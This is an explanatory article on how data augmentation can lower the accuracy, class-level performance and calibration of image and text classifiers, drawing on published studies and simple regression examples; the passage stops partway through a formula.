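# When Data Augmentation Harms Generalisation in Vision and Language Models

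## What is data augmentation, and what does it assume?

Data augmentation is the practice of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of existing examples. A photograph labelled "cat" can be mirrored and keep its label, and a film review labelled "positive" can have some words replaced with synonyms and keep its label. Developers of image classifiers almost always use augmentation because it usually raises accuracy and doesn't require anyone to collect or label new data. But it can also lower accuracy. The effect depends largely on two assumptions about the altered copy, which hold for some transformations and fail for others.

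A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and returns a label. To train one, developers gather n examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and run a program that adjusts the many numbers inside the function step by step until its outputs mostly match the labels. They keep some pairs out of training, and the share of these that the classifier labels correctly is its test accuracy. Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not used in training. A large model can memorise its training examples and score almost perfectly on them, then fail on the test, which is called overfitting. Augmentation works against overfitting by varying the training examples. For instance, memorising the exact pixels of a photograph is less useful if the photograph is cropped differently each time it is used in training.

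In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on test data from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner or reviews of a different kind of product.

### Common transformations

Image augmentation had a head start, which Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, put down to how easily one can think of changes to a picture that leave its label alone. Text is harder. It is discrete, as Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, point out, and changing one word can change the meaning of the whole sentence. These are the transformations that come up most often:

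| Data | Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Flip, rotation, shift | Mirrors, turns or moves the whole picture |
| | Random crop | Cuts out part of the picture, usually enlarging it to full size |
| | Colour change | Alters brightness, contrast or hue |
| | Noise, blur | Adds random variation to the pixels, or smooths them |
| | Cutout | Blanks out a patch |
| | Mixup | Averages two pictures pixel by pixel, and their labels in the same proportion |
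| | Cut-and-paste | Puts an object from one picture on the background of another |
| | Style transfer, generation | Repaints a picture in another style, or makes a new one with an image generator |
| Text | Synonym replacement | Exchanges words for synonyms |
| | Random insertion | Adds a synonym of one of the words at a random place |
| | Random swap | Makes two words change places |
| | Random deletion | Drops each word with a fixed probability |
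| | Character noise | Misspells words |
| | Model-based replacement | Puts in words that a language model rates as likely in that place |
| | Back-translation | Translates the text into another language and back |
| | Rewriting | Has a language model paraphrase the text |

*EDA* (2019), short for Easy Data Augmentation, is a method for small text datasets that applies one of four operations at random to each sentence: synonym replacement, insertion, swap or deletion.

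Nearly every entry in the table has a setting for augmentation strength, which limits how far an example may be changed, such as the largest rotation angle, the smallest crop or the share of words altered. This setting matters as much as the choice of transformation. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of ten degrees, but after 180 degrees it looks like a 9. In *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text transformations, random deletion has a default probability of 0.25, so a twelve-word sentence loses three words on average. According to the documentation, this is likely to change the meaning.

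### The ordinary risk and the augmented risk

Training needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the classifier's output f(x) departs from the label y. What developers would like to minimise is the risk, the average loss over all the data the model will ever meet:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nobody has all the data needed to compute this, so training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand. With augmentation, the training program draws a random transformation t for each example and uses (t(x), y) in place of (x, y).

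| Training without augmentation | Training with augmentation |
|---|---|
| (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) | (1/n) Σᵢ Eₜ[ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ] |

Eₜ is the average over the random choice of t. If t flips the picture half the time and otherwise leaves it alone, each photograph contributes half its own loss plus half the loss of its mirror image. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, set out the same two formulas and explain the difference geometrically. The ordinary average approximates the unknown distribution with n isolated points, and the augmented one replaces each point with a small cloud of variants. The augmented average is a better estimate of R if the variants fall where real examples lie; otherwise it is biased, and the bias can outweigh the benefit.

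In practice, the program draws a new transformation t each time it uses an example. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) call this dynamic augmentation in *Affinity and Diversity*, and distinguish it from static augmentation, in which developers alter the dataset once before training. Under either method, ten crops of one photograph are not equivalent to ten separate photographs, because each crop depends on the original. Zheng and Teng (2026) therefore keep the number of samples at n in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, however many times t is applied. They also need a second formula for mixup, because it changes the label as well as the input, which (t(x), y) does not represent.

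The model is still judged by R, its risk on unaltered data. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, split the gap between R and the augmented training loss into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of examples, the second from applying only a few transformations to each, and the third is the difference between the risk on real data and the risk on augmented data. Their bound on the third part depends only on how far the distribution of augmented pairs lies from the distribution of real pairs, so adding more examples or transformations does not lower the bound.

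### Two assumptions

That distance is zero when the pair (t(x), y) is exactly as likely as (x, y). This requires the transformation to be label-preserving, meaning the original label is still correct for t(x), and distribution-preserving, meaning t(x) is about as likely as x in the data the model will be used on.

Discussions of augmentation usually mention the assumption that transformations preserve labels, but not the assumption that transformed examples are about as likely as the originals. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, call the first assumption explicit and the second implicit, and they call a failure of the second distributional symmetry breaking. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) does state the second assumption, that an example and its transformed version have approximately the same distribution, and much of the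 mathematical case for augmentation relies on similar premises. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, assumed only that the labels stay correct and proved that augmentation can then harm accuracy.

Rotating an image by 180 degrees can violate either assumption without violating the other. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so its label is wrong, but the image is still a likely one because real data contain many 9s. A photograph of a coffee mug turned upside down is still correctly labelled "mug", but hardly anyone photographs mugs that way up.

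Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and augmentation rotates each image by 180 degrees with probability one half. Half of the 9-shaped training images are now labelled "6", and if the shapes match perfectly, a classifier can do no better than chance. Real handwritten digits match less closely. Lawrence and colleagues treat the case as a change in distribution rather than in labels, arguing that the two digits merely look similar and that classifiers can still tell them apart with high accuracy. Bouyahia and colleagues treat it as a change of label. The two groups disagree about how closely a rotated 6 matches a real 9, and if the 6 is sloppy enough, its label is wrong after rotation.

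In text, a single transformation can break either assumption, depending on which word it changes. For example, random deletion could remove "not" from the negative review "The plot was not worth following". The result is a fluent sentence that many reviewers might write, but the label "negative" is now false. If it removed "was" instead, the label would still be true, but few reviewers would write the sentence. Random swapping can cause the same problem. In an example from Bayer and colleagues, one swap changes a review whose writer disliked the film and enjoyed the popcorn into one whose writer likes the film and dislikes the popcorn.

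The mathematics separates the assumptions too. Bouyahia and colleagues measure the distance between real and augmented data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. Write p for the real distribution and q for the augmented one. A standard identity then gives

KL( p(x, y) ‖ q(x, y) ) = KL( p(x) ‖ q(x) ) + Eₓ[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) ) ]

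The first term on the right compares the inputs, and the second compares their labels, averaged over real inputs. For the idealised 6s and 9s, the input term is zero and the label term is log 2. For a set of kitchenware photographs, all upright until the program turns half of them upside down, the label term is zero and the input term is log 2. Both cases put the same number into the bound, but the harm can be very different, so the divergence helps to show where harm can come from but is a poor guide to how much there will be. The digit classifier is reduced to guessing, whereas a model with enough capacity to fit both upright and upturned mugs may lose nothing. A model without that capacity may get worse on the upright ones, which is the kind of case that Shao and colleagues constructed.

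Few transformations preserve the label every time. Surveys of text augmentation call the probability that a transformation preserves the label its safety. Safer transformations do not always help more. Pluščec and Šnajder note that random swap and deletion, which can change the label, improved accuracy more than synonym replacement and insertion, which mostly do not. That result comes from small datasets, and Bayer and colleagues list four later studies in which EDA, which combines all four operations, lowered the score in some cases. The benefit of added variety seems able to outweigh the harm from a modest rate of wrong labels, but not reliably.

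### Three faults

An altered copy can go wrong in three ways. The most obvious is a wrong label, as with the rotated 6 and the missing "not". The harm comes from the mismatch, so a transformation that changes the correct label is harmless if the recorded label is updated to match. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) describes deliberately changing both the text and the label. The data were pairs of sentences, labelled for whether one follows from the other. A script added "not" to the second sentence, for example to say that a dog was not playing in the park, and changed the label from "entailment" to "contradiction".

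A copy can also have the right label but be a poor input, because it is either improbable or uninformative. The upturned mug is improbable. Bouyahia and colleagues mention an uninformative case, in which a large shift pushes the object out of the frame. If a photograph of a dog on a lawn loses the dog, the model learns to associate the label "dog" with grass. For text, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EDA's simple edits often make large language models worse at most tasks. It attributes this to a shift in which words occur and to disrupted links between distant parts of a text.

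The remaining fault is an artefact, a trace of the editing process that happens to correlate with the label, so the model can use the trace and ignore the object. For *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a detector to find particular household products. They cut the products out of photographs, pasted them on pictures of rooms, and tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens. Plain pasting left a faint edge around every product, and the detector learned to rely on these edges. It scored 65.9 in mean average precision, a measure of detection quality out of 100. The score rose to 73.7 when they trained on several versions of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended, so that no one kind of edge marked a product. Smoothing every edge the same way did not always help, and Poisson blending alone scored 58.4, lower than plain pasting. *Learning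 from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) reports that image generators can still leave artefacts, and that accuracy does not necessarily grow with the volume of generated data.

An augmented example can look unnatural to a person without having any of the three faults. The composite kitchens had inconsistent lighting and objects in implausible places, but they trained a good detector. Cutout and mixup produce pictures that no camera would take, yet Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite both as significant improvements. They judge a transformation instead by its affinity (how much accuracy a cleanly trained model loses on the altered images) and its diversity (how hard the altered images are to fit). A faulty example can also look natural, as the review without its "not" does.

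### Kinds of harm

A fall in in-distribution accuracy is the easiest harm to notice, because developers measure that accuracy anyway. Out-of-distribution accuracy can rise at the same time. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026), which studies network traffic rather than images or text, reports better results on traffic from new sources and, for some models, worse results on familiar traffic. Whether that counts as harm depends on where the model will be used. A transformation may also bring no benefit out of distribution, where people often hope for it most. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five image augmentations with plain training, testing the models on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar kinds of picture. One of the five, StyleAug, which changes an image's style,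 did not improve robustness.

Average accuracy can hide losses in particular classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes augmentation that gives the best average accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, but lowers accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. A loss of 20 percentage points in one class out of a thousand lowers the average by only 0.02 percentage points, so people would notice it only by checking each class separately.

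Augmentation can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) warns that common methods give fully certain labels to images so heavily altered that even human raters would be unsure of them. A model trained this way may learn to make overconfident predictions on inputs unlike its training data. Making labels less certain for more heavily altered images improved calibration on three image benchmarks. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found underconfidence instead when they combined augmentations that soften labels with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Each technique improved calibration on its own, but combining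 them made the predictions underconfident even as accuracy rose further.

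## Must an augmented sample look realistic to help?

An augmented sample does not have to look realistic to help, although people long assumed it did. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trace this assumption to a 1992 paper on speech recognition, which defended altered recordings as "extremely close to the original data" and therefore as good as more data. On this view, a transformation should shift the data as little as possible.

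The blanked-out patches of cutout and the blended pictures of mixup don't fit this view. Mixup takes two examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), draws a random number λ between 0 and 1, and trains on the blend

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′,  ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so with λ = 0.7, a cat and a lorry become a picture and a label that are both 70% cat. The blend may also resemble a real image that has a different label. Even so, in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that mixup raised accuracy from 75.8% to 79.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Cutout is less dependable, since it helps on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, but not on ImageNet.

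### Affinity and diversity

To measure what makes an augmentation work, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, many of them the same transformation at different strengths or probabilities. Their models scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 76.1% on ImageNet with random crops only.

The first measure, affinity, starts from a model m trained on clean data. Its accuracy A is measured twice, on a clean validation set D and on a copy D′ in which every image has been altered once:

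affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D)

An affinity of zero means no shift in accuracy, and −15 means the model's accuracy is 15 percentage points lower on the altered images. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, affinity measures only shifts that affect the model's accuracy. In the study's example of two classes of points on a plane, moving the points parallel to the boundary between the classes increases the divergence but leaves affinity at zero, because no point crosses the boundary. Measuring affinity also takes little enough compute to be a practical check before training, since one model trained on clean data can be used for every augmentation.

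The second measure, diversity, is the average loss L at the end of training on the augmented data:

diversity = E[ L(augmented training data) ]

The reasoning is that varied data are harder to fit. Measuring diversity requires a full training run for each augmentation, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted accuracy. Several augmentations with an affinity below −15 beat the clean CIFAR-10 baseline by more than two points, including cutout with a 16-pixel square, which covers a quarter of the image, and a 45-degree rotation applied to half the images. An augmentation that erased the whole image would have high diversity because it would be very hard to fit, but the model would learn nothing from it. The two measures together predicted accuracy much better. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher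 affinity consistently produced more accurate models, and at similar affinity, more diversity generally helped.

Rotating images by exactly 60 degrees shows the trade-off. As the researchers raised the probability of rotating each image from 10% to 90%, affinity fell linearly, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability. This is probably because the model trains on few rotated images at 10%, and at 90% it trains on few upright images like those in the test set.

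In *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, the conference version of the study, Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021) turned both measures into ratios to the clean model's values and added a numerical check. For each pair of augmentations, they checked whether the one that gave higher accuracy also had higher affinity or higher diversity. It did in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two measures unrelated to accuracy or to each other would meet this criterion 75% of the time, and measures that trade off against each other, as these often do, would meet it more often. The comparisons that hold one measure fixed are more convincing.

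### Switching augmentation off

Some augmentations that harm a model can help it if they stop partway through training. Turning every CIFAR-10 training image upside down lowered test accuracy by almost 50 points. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did this for only the first third of training and then used clean images, the model's final accuracy was above the 89.7% baseline.

Ending training on clean images helps partly because it returns the model to the kind of data it will be tested on. For many harmful augmentations, this only brought accuracy back to the baseline. But switching also supplies new images, since a model trained only on mirrored photographs has never seen the originals. With a well-timed switch, mirroring every image beat the usual practice of mirroring half of them throughout. The researchers tried a range of switching points and kept the best. On ImageNet they chose it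 by test accuracy, which probably overstates the gains there.

He et al. had already proposed finishing training on clean data, for augmentations that help even without this step. On CIFAR-100 they trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data) with a strong augmentation, then for 50 more with only ordinary crops and flips. They tested mixup and AutoAugment, a program that searches for good combinations of transformations. They then used their ImageNet models as the starting point for an object detector.

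| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 75.8 | 76.4 | 72.0 |
| Mixup throughout | 79.0 | 77.5 | 67.4 |
| Mixup, then crops and flips | 80.9 | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment throughout | 79.3 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| AutoAugment, then crops and flips | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.1 |

The gains on ImageNet classification are small, but the detection scores differ a lot. Mixup improved the classifier but lowered the score of a detector built on it by 4.6 points. He et al. suggest that a classifier can ignore where an object is, and that strong augmentation encourages it to, but that a detector needs this information. Ending the classifier's training with a short period on ordinary images more than recovered the lost points.

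They argue that finishing on ordinary images helps because strong augmentation leads the model to a good region of possible solutions but keeps it from settling there. After mixup, the loss on clean CIFAR-100 training images was about 90 times as high as after ordinary training. Finishing on ordinary images removed nearly all of this excess. Longer training alone did not have the same effect. Extending training with AutoAugment from 400 to 1,000 epochs lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.2%, and finishing on ordinary images then raised it to 80.4%.

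He and colleagues switch near the end, whereas Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that switching much earlier sometimes works best. This may be because He and colleagues started from augmentations that already worked, while the second study included ones as damaging as turning every image upside down.

### How many real images is an augmentation worth?

Accuracy gains are hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, converted them into numbers of real images. They trained models on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10 with about 190,000 usable training images, and fitted a curve of the form

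f(x) = ax⁻ᶜ + b

to the accuracy reached with x images. They fitted one curve without augmentation, f_ref, and one for each augmentation, f_aug. The number of extra real images that an augmentation is worth is then

v(x) = f_ref⁻¹( f_aug(x) ) − x

The benefit of an augmentation can be expressed as the number of extra unaugmented images needed to reach the same accuracy. Training on 48,000 images with random horizontal flips gave the same accuracy as training on about 90,000 images without flips, so the flips were equivalent to about 42,000 extra images.

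The next table gives the ratio instead. A value of 2 means augmentation did as well as doubling the data, and a value below 1 means it did harm. Every model was trained on 48,000 CINIC-10 images, and the columns differ only in the test set. The CIFAR-10 images were processed slightly differently, and the corrupted version adds noise, blur and similar damage. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation from a list of 14.

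| Augmentation | CINIC-10 test | CIFAR-10 test | Corrupted CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | no equivalent |
| TrivialAugment | 2.12 | 4.78 (extrapolated) | no equivalent |

"No equivalent" means that, according to the fitted curve, no number of extra CINIC-10 images would match the augmentation. This is an extrapolation, but the direction of the effect is clear. Blur had the effect of discarding about a quarter of the data on the familiar test, but it helped greatly on the corrupted test, where some of the images are blurred. Horizontal flips, which produce plausible photographs, did the reverse. So it matters which data an augmented image is compared with, because it can be unlike anything in the training set and still resemble the images the model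 will receive in use.

The exchange rate also changes with the amount of real data. Varied but unrealistic policies such as TrivialAugment, combined with flips and crops, gave the largest gains on small datasets, but their benefit shrank fastest as real images were added. Horizontal flips helped less at first but stayed useful longer, up to about 350,000 images if the curves hold that far beyond the available data. This fits the split between affinity and diversity. The policies add variety that small datasets lack, but once a dataset is large enough to have that variety already, only the harm from the distribution shift remains.

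### Flat minima

Augmentation also has benefits beyond invariance, which here means giving the same output for an image and its mirror image. Geiping and colleagues compared flip augmentation with networks that have this invariance built in. Augmentation performed better on small and medium datasets, and the invariant networks caught up only as the data grew.

One proposed explanation is that augmentation leads training to flatter minima of the loss, which many researchers associate with better generalisation. In a flat minimum, small changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) barely raise the loss. Geiping and colleagues measured flatness as the average distance that the parameters could move in a random direction before the loss on clean data reached 1.0. For one network on CIFAR-10, the distance was 11.4 without augmentation, 16.3 with flips and crops, and 20.1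 with TrivialAugment added. For a smaller network on CIFAR-100, however, flips and crops left the distance unchanged at 7.8.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a theory of why this happens. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ. The argument has three steps:

1. For a small change δ to the input there is a change Δ to the parameters with the same effect, f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ), and the reverse also holds.
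2. If augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, a model that fits them all has low loss throughout that neighbourhood. By the first step it also has low loss for a whole neighbourhood of parameters, which is a flat minimum.
3. A wider flat region gives a tighter upper bound on the error on data from a different source.

The practical advice is to surround each training image with many copies that differ only slightly from it. To test this, the study measured how often five augmentations produce near-copies and how well models trained with each one handle corrupted images. AugMix blends altered versions of an image back into it, PixMix blends in other pictures, RandAugment applies random transformations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug repaint the image with a neural network.

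| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 copies within distance 0.1 of the original | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 2.0% | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.6% | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0% | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 70.9% |

The methods that produced some near-copies helped and the two that produced none did harm, but density otherwise predicts the benefit poorly. PixMix produced far fewer near-copies than AugMix and had the lowest error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment covered the neighbourhood about equally well, but AugMix lowered the error on corrupted images by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. StyleAug did badly elsewhere but had the highest score of the five on PACS, which tests models on unfamiliar styles of picture, such as sketches. The large changes StyleAug makes are probably the relevant ones there. The theory also leaves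 out mixup, because mixup changes the label.

Near-copies therefore seem to be a sensible ingredient for robustness to corruption. The evidence doesn't support preferring them to larger changes in general.

### Do very large image models still need it?

If augmentation mainly supplies variety, enough real data should make much of it unnecessary. The hardest test is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels. Usually, the model receives two altered views of the same picture and is trained to produce similar outputs for them. Researchers believed that this could not work without strong colour changes, because the model would match views by simple cues such as their colours. Earlier experiments supported this belief, with two well-known methods, SimCLR and BYOL, losing 27.6 and 13.1 points on ImageNet when researchers used only cropping and resizing.

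In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Meta's DINOv2 method on datasets of up to 142 million images. They removed colour changes, blur, flips and random resizing, and kept only masking, which hides patches of the picture, and crops of a fixed scale. When trained on the largest dataset, the model reached 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.4% with the full set of augmentations.

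They also tested the effects of variety and invariance separately. In one version, they applied the same random colour change to every view of a picture, so the model still saw many colourings but had no reason to ignore colour. This lowered the score by 1.3 points with ImageNet's standard 1.3 million training images, and by 0.4 points with 142 million. Most of the benefit evidently came from the extra variety.

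Hand-designed augmentation sometimes hurt performance. For a model trained on images from 22,000 ImageNet classes, removing it raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1% and on satellite images of fire risk from 59.0% to 60.9%. Scores also rose on three of four collections of chest X-rays, but accuracy on company logos fell from 80.1% to 76.9%.

Two findings limit the conclusion. The gap between training with and without the hand-designed augmentations grew with model size, from 0.6 points for the smaller models to 1.5 for the largest, which suggests bigger models need more data or more augmentation. The result also depends on tuning. With only crops and resizing on the standard ImageNet set, accuracy was 49.6% under settings meant for large datasets and 78.7% under settings meant for small ones. Some of the earlier evidence that augmentation is indispensable may therefore be due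 to poorly chosen settings.

### What realism predicts

A single altered copy tends to be a better substitute for the original when it looks more realistic. Geiping and colleagues replaced each of 48,000 images with one fixed copy. Flipped copies were worth 0.99 of the originals, and TrivialAugment copies only 0.72. With four different copies of each image, TrivialAugment rose to 1.23, surpassing the original data, and with 32 copies it reached 1.87, slightly more than flips. Looking at one sample therefore doesn't show how useful an augmentation is, because the benefit comes from the whole collection.

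Realism also doesn't show which changes are harmful. He and colleagues compare two ways of altering pictures of digits. Inverting the colours can produce digits in colours that the dataset never contains, yet it works well as an augmentation. Mirroring keeps the colours and strokes intact, but developers avoid it because a digit's direction helps identify it. In measurements by Geiping and colleagues, random horizontal flips made 48,000 images of handwritten digits worth about 19,000. A transformation can distort an image heavily and still be useful if it preserves the features that determine the label, but even a slight change to those features can ruin the image as a training example.

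The clearest evidence that unrealistic augmentation can help comes from an artificial task that Geiping and colleagues built from ten photographs. Each class consisted of one photograph rotated to every possible angle, and the model had to identify the photograph at angles absent from training. Rotation cannot mirror or crop a picture, so no flipped or cropped training image could match a test image. Both augmentations still improved accuracy, and crops, which offer many more distinct variants than flips, improved it far more.

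## Can augmentation hurt when every label stays correct?

Augmentation can lower accuracy even when every altered copy has the correct label. Whether the copies improve a model also depends on how common such inputs are in real data, and on which model training produces when many fit the examples equally well.

### When altered inputs are as likely as the originals

The case for augmentation is strongest when a transformation leaves the data distribution exactly unchanged. Under that condition, *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* proves that averaging over transformations lowers variance without adding bias. Variance is how much a result would change between datasets of the same kind, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging the results from many such datasets.

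Let f(x) be any quantity that depends on the data x, such as an estimate or a loss, and let g be a random transformation from a set G, such as the four quarter turns of an image. The average over transformations is

f̄(x) = E_g[ f(gx) ]

If X and gX have the same distribution, then

E[ f̄(X) ] = E[ f(X) ]

Var[ f(X) ] = Var[ f̄(X) ] + E_X[ Var_g f(gX) ]

By the first equation, averaging adds no bias. The last term of the second equation is the variation of f among the transformed versions of one example. This term can't be negative, so averaging never raises the variance, and it lowers the variance most when f differs a lot from version to version. The proof requires G to be a group, meaning that it contains the reverse of each of its transformations and the combined effect of any two. Rotations and flips meet this condition, but crops don't, because no transformation can restore the part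 of the picture that a crop removes.

A simulation in the same work uses lists of 100 numbers whose true values are the same forwards and backwards, as a simple model of a symmetrical face. Each number has independent noise of variance 1. Adding the reversed list cut the mean squared error from about 1 to about 0.5, because each true value then had two independent measurements.

Real data are rarely exactly symmetric, so averaging adds some bias. Suppose the true values at two mirrored positions differ by 0.2, and a researcher estimates each from n examples. Without augmentation, the mean squared error is 1/n. Averaging the two positions halves the variance but shifts each estimate by 0.1, so the error becomes 1/(2n) + 0.01. Augmentation therefore helps with fewer than 50 examples and hurts with more. *A Group-Theoretic Framework* gives a general bound of the same form, in which the change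 in error is at most the added bias minus the variance removed. The bias term grows with the distance between results on the original data and results on the transformed data. This agrees with Geiping and colleagues' finding that unrealistic augmentations lose their benefit fastest as the number of real images grows.

The guarantee for exact symmetry applies to the average of many estimates, each from a differently transformed dataset, but developers usually train a single model on all the transformed copies together. The exact calculation of the gain for a single model assumes far more examples than parameters, but large neural networks often have more parameters than examples.

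### A correct example that makes the model worse

A model with more parameters than training examples can fit its data in many ways, and the training method determines which fit it ends up with. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adding one correctly labelled example can result in a fit that generalises worse.

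Their example is a linear regression without noise. Each input x is three numbers, and the correct output is θ*·x, where θ* holds the three true coefficients. The method picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training examples, which is called the minimum-norm solution. The inputs e₁, e₂ and e₃ have a 1 in the first, second and third place respectively, and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, c) and the only training input is e₃. Its label, c, determines the third coefficient but gives no information about the other two, so the method sets them to zero and returns (0, 0, c).

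Now add the input e₁ + e₂ with its correct label, 1. If c is also 1, this input has the same label as e₃, so it qualifies as a label-preserving copy. The first two coefficients must now add up to 1, and the shortest vector that fits the data is (½, ½, c).

The risk is the squared error in each coefficient, weighted by how much real inputs vary in that direction:

risk = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

In this example, the inputs have covariance matrix Σ = diag(1, 7, 1), so their variance is seven times as large in the second direction as in the other two.

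| Training inputs | Estimate | Error in the coefficients | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₃ | (0, 0, c) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| e₃ and e₁ + e₂ | (½, ½, c) | (−½, ½, 0) | 1 × ¼ + 7 × ¼ = 2 |

The new estimate's squared distance from the true coefficients, (1, 0, c), falls from 1 to ½, but the risk doubles because half of the remaining error now lies in the direction where inputs vary most. The extra example determines only the sum of the first two coefficients, and the method divides that sum evenly, regardless of which coefficient matters more for real inputs.

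With these true coefficients, the extra example does harm whenever the variance in the second direction is more than three times the variance in the first. For any augmentation in this kind of regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

reduction in risk = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

where v is the part of the truth that the extra data newly reveal and w is the part that remains unknown. The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The term 2wᵀΣv can be negative, and it measures the cost of moving error into directions that the data leave undetermined. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), so the benefit is 2, the cost is 3, and the risk rises by 1.

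The theorem also implies that augmentation is safe in some cases. It can't raise the risk if inputs vary equally in every direction. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, the same extra example lowers the risk from 1 to ½. Augmentation is also safe if the original and added examples together determine every coefficient. Adding e₂ with its correct label, 0, would reduce the risk to zero, so further augmentation can undo the harm caused by earlier augmentation. A single extra example is safe if it lies along one of the principal directions of the input distribution, as e₁ does.

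A second example is fitting a smooth curve to a staircase. A few training points lie almost on a straight line, and that line predicts most of the staircase well. Augmentation adds points just to the left and right of each training point, all at the correct height. Each added pair is level with its training point, so the smoothest curve through all the points has to flatten there. The curve then matches the local shape of the staircase but loses the overall trend, and its predictions farther out are badly wrong.

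Neural networks show a similar pattern in adversarial training, which makes tiny changes to each image, chosen to mislead the current model. People can barely see these changes, but training on them lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The gap shrank when Raghunathan and colleagues added more labelled images, as one would expect if the harm came from having too few examples. This is evidence against explanations in which robustness and accuracy conflict however much data there is, but it doesn't show that networks go wrong in the same way as the regression.

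To reduce the harm, they used robust self-training. A normally trained model first labels a large set of unlabelled images, which are then added to the labelled ones for adversarial training. They proved that, for linear regression without noise, this method never raises the risk on ordinary inputs, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, using 500,000 extra images raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of normal training. Random rotations and shifts, by contrast, improved a smaller network's accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1% even without self-training.

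### Useful clues that augmentation removes

In the three-coefficient example, the augmentation was incomplete. Lawrence and colleagues study what happens when a model trains on every possible transformed copy. They also use linear regression, with n examples, d features and noise of variance σ²:

y = x·β + ε

The transformations do not change the true coefficients β, so every label is correct apart from the noise. The inputs need not be symmetric. Training on all the copies is then equivalent to regression on the invariant features alone, meaning the d₀ features that no transformation changes.

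Suppose first that there are more examples than features and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. Augmentation then always lowers the expected risk, even if the inputs are highly asymmetric:

| | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation | σ²d / (n − d − 1) |
| With full augmentation | σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) |

With 100 examples and 50 features, 10 of them invariant, the risk falls from 1.02σ² to 0.11σ². Asymmetry adds no bias here, because the true function is invariant and the model can represent it. Training on the original data and then averaging the fitted model over the transformations is less safe, because correlations between invariant and other features can raise the risk without limit.

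With more features than examples, augmentation can do harm even if the data are perfectly symmetric. For inputs that vary equally in every direction and a β of length 1, the minimum-norm solution on the invariant features has a risk of approximately

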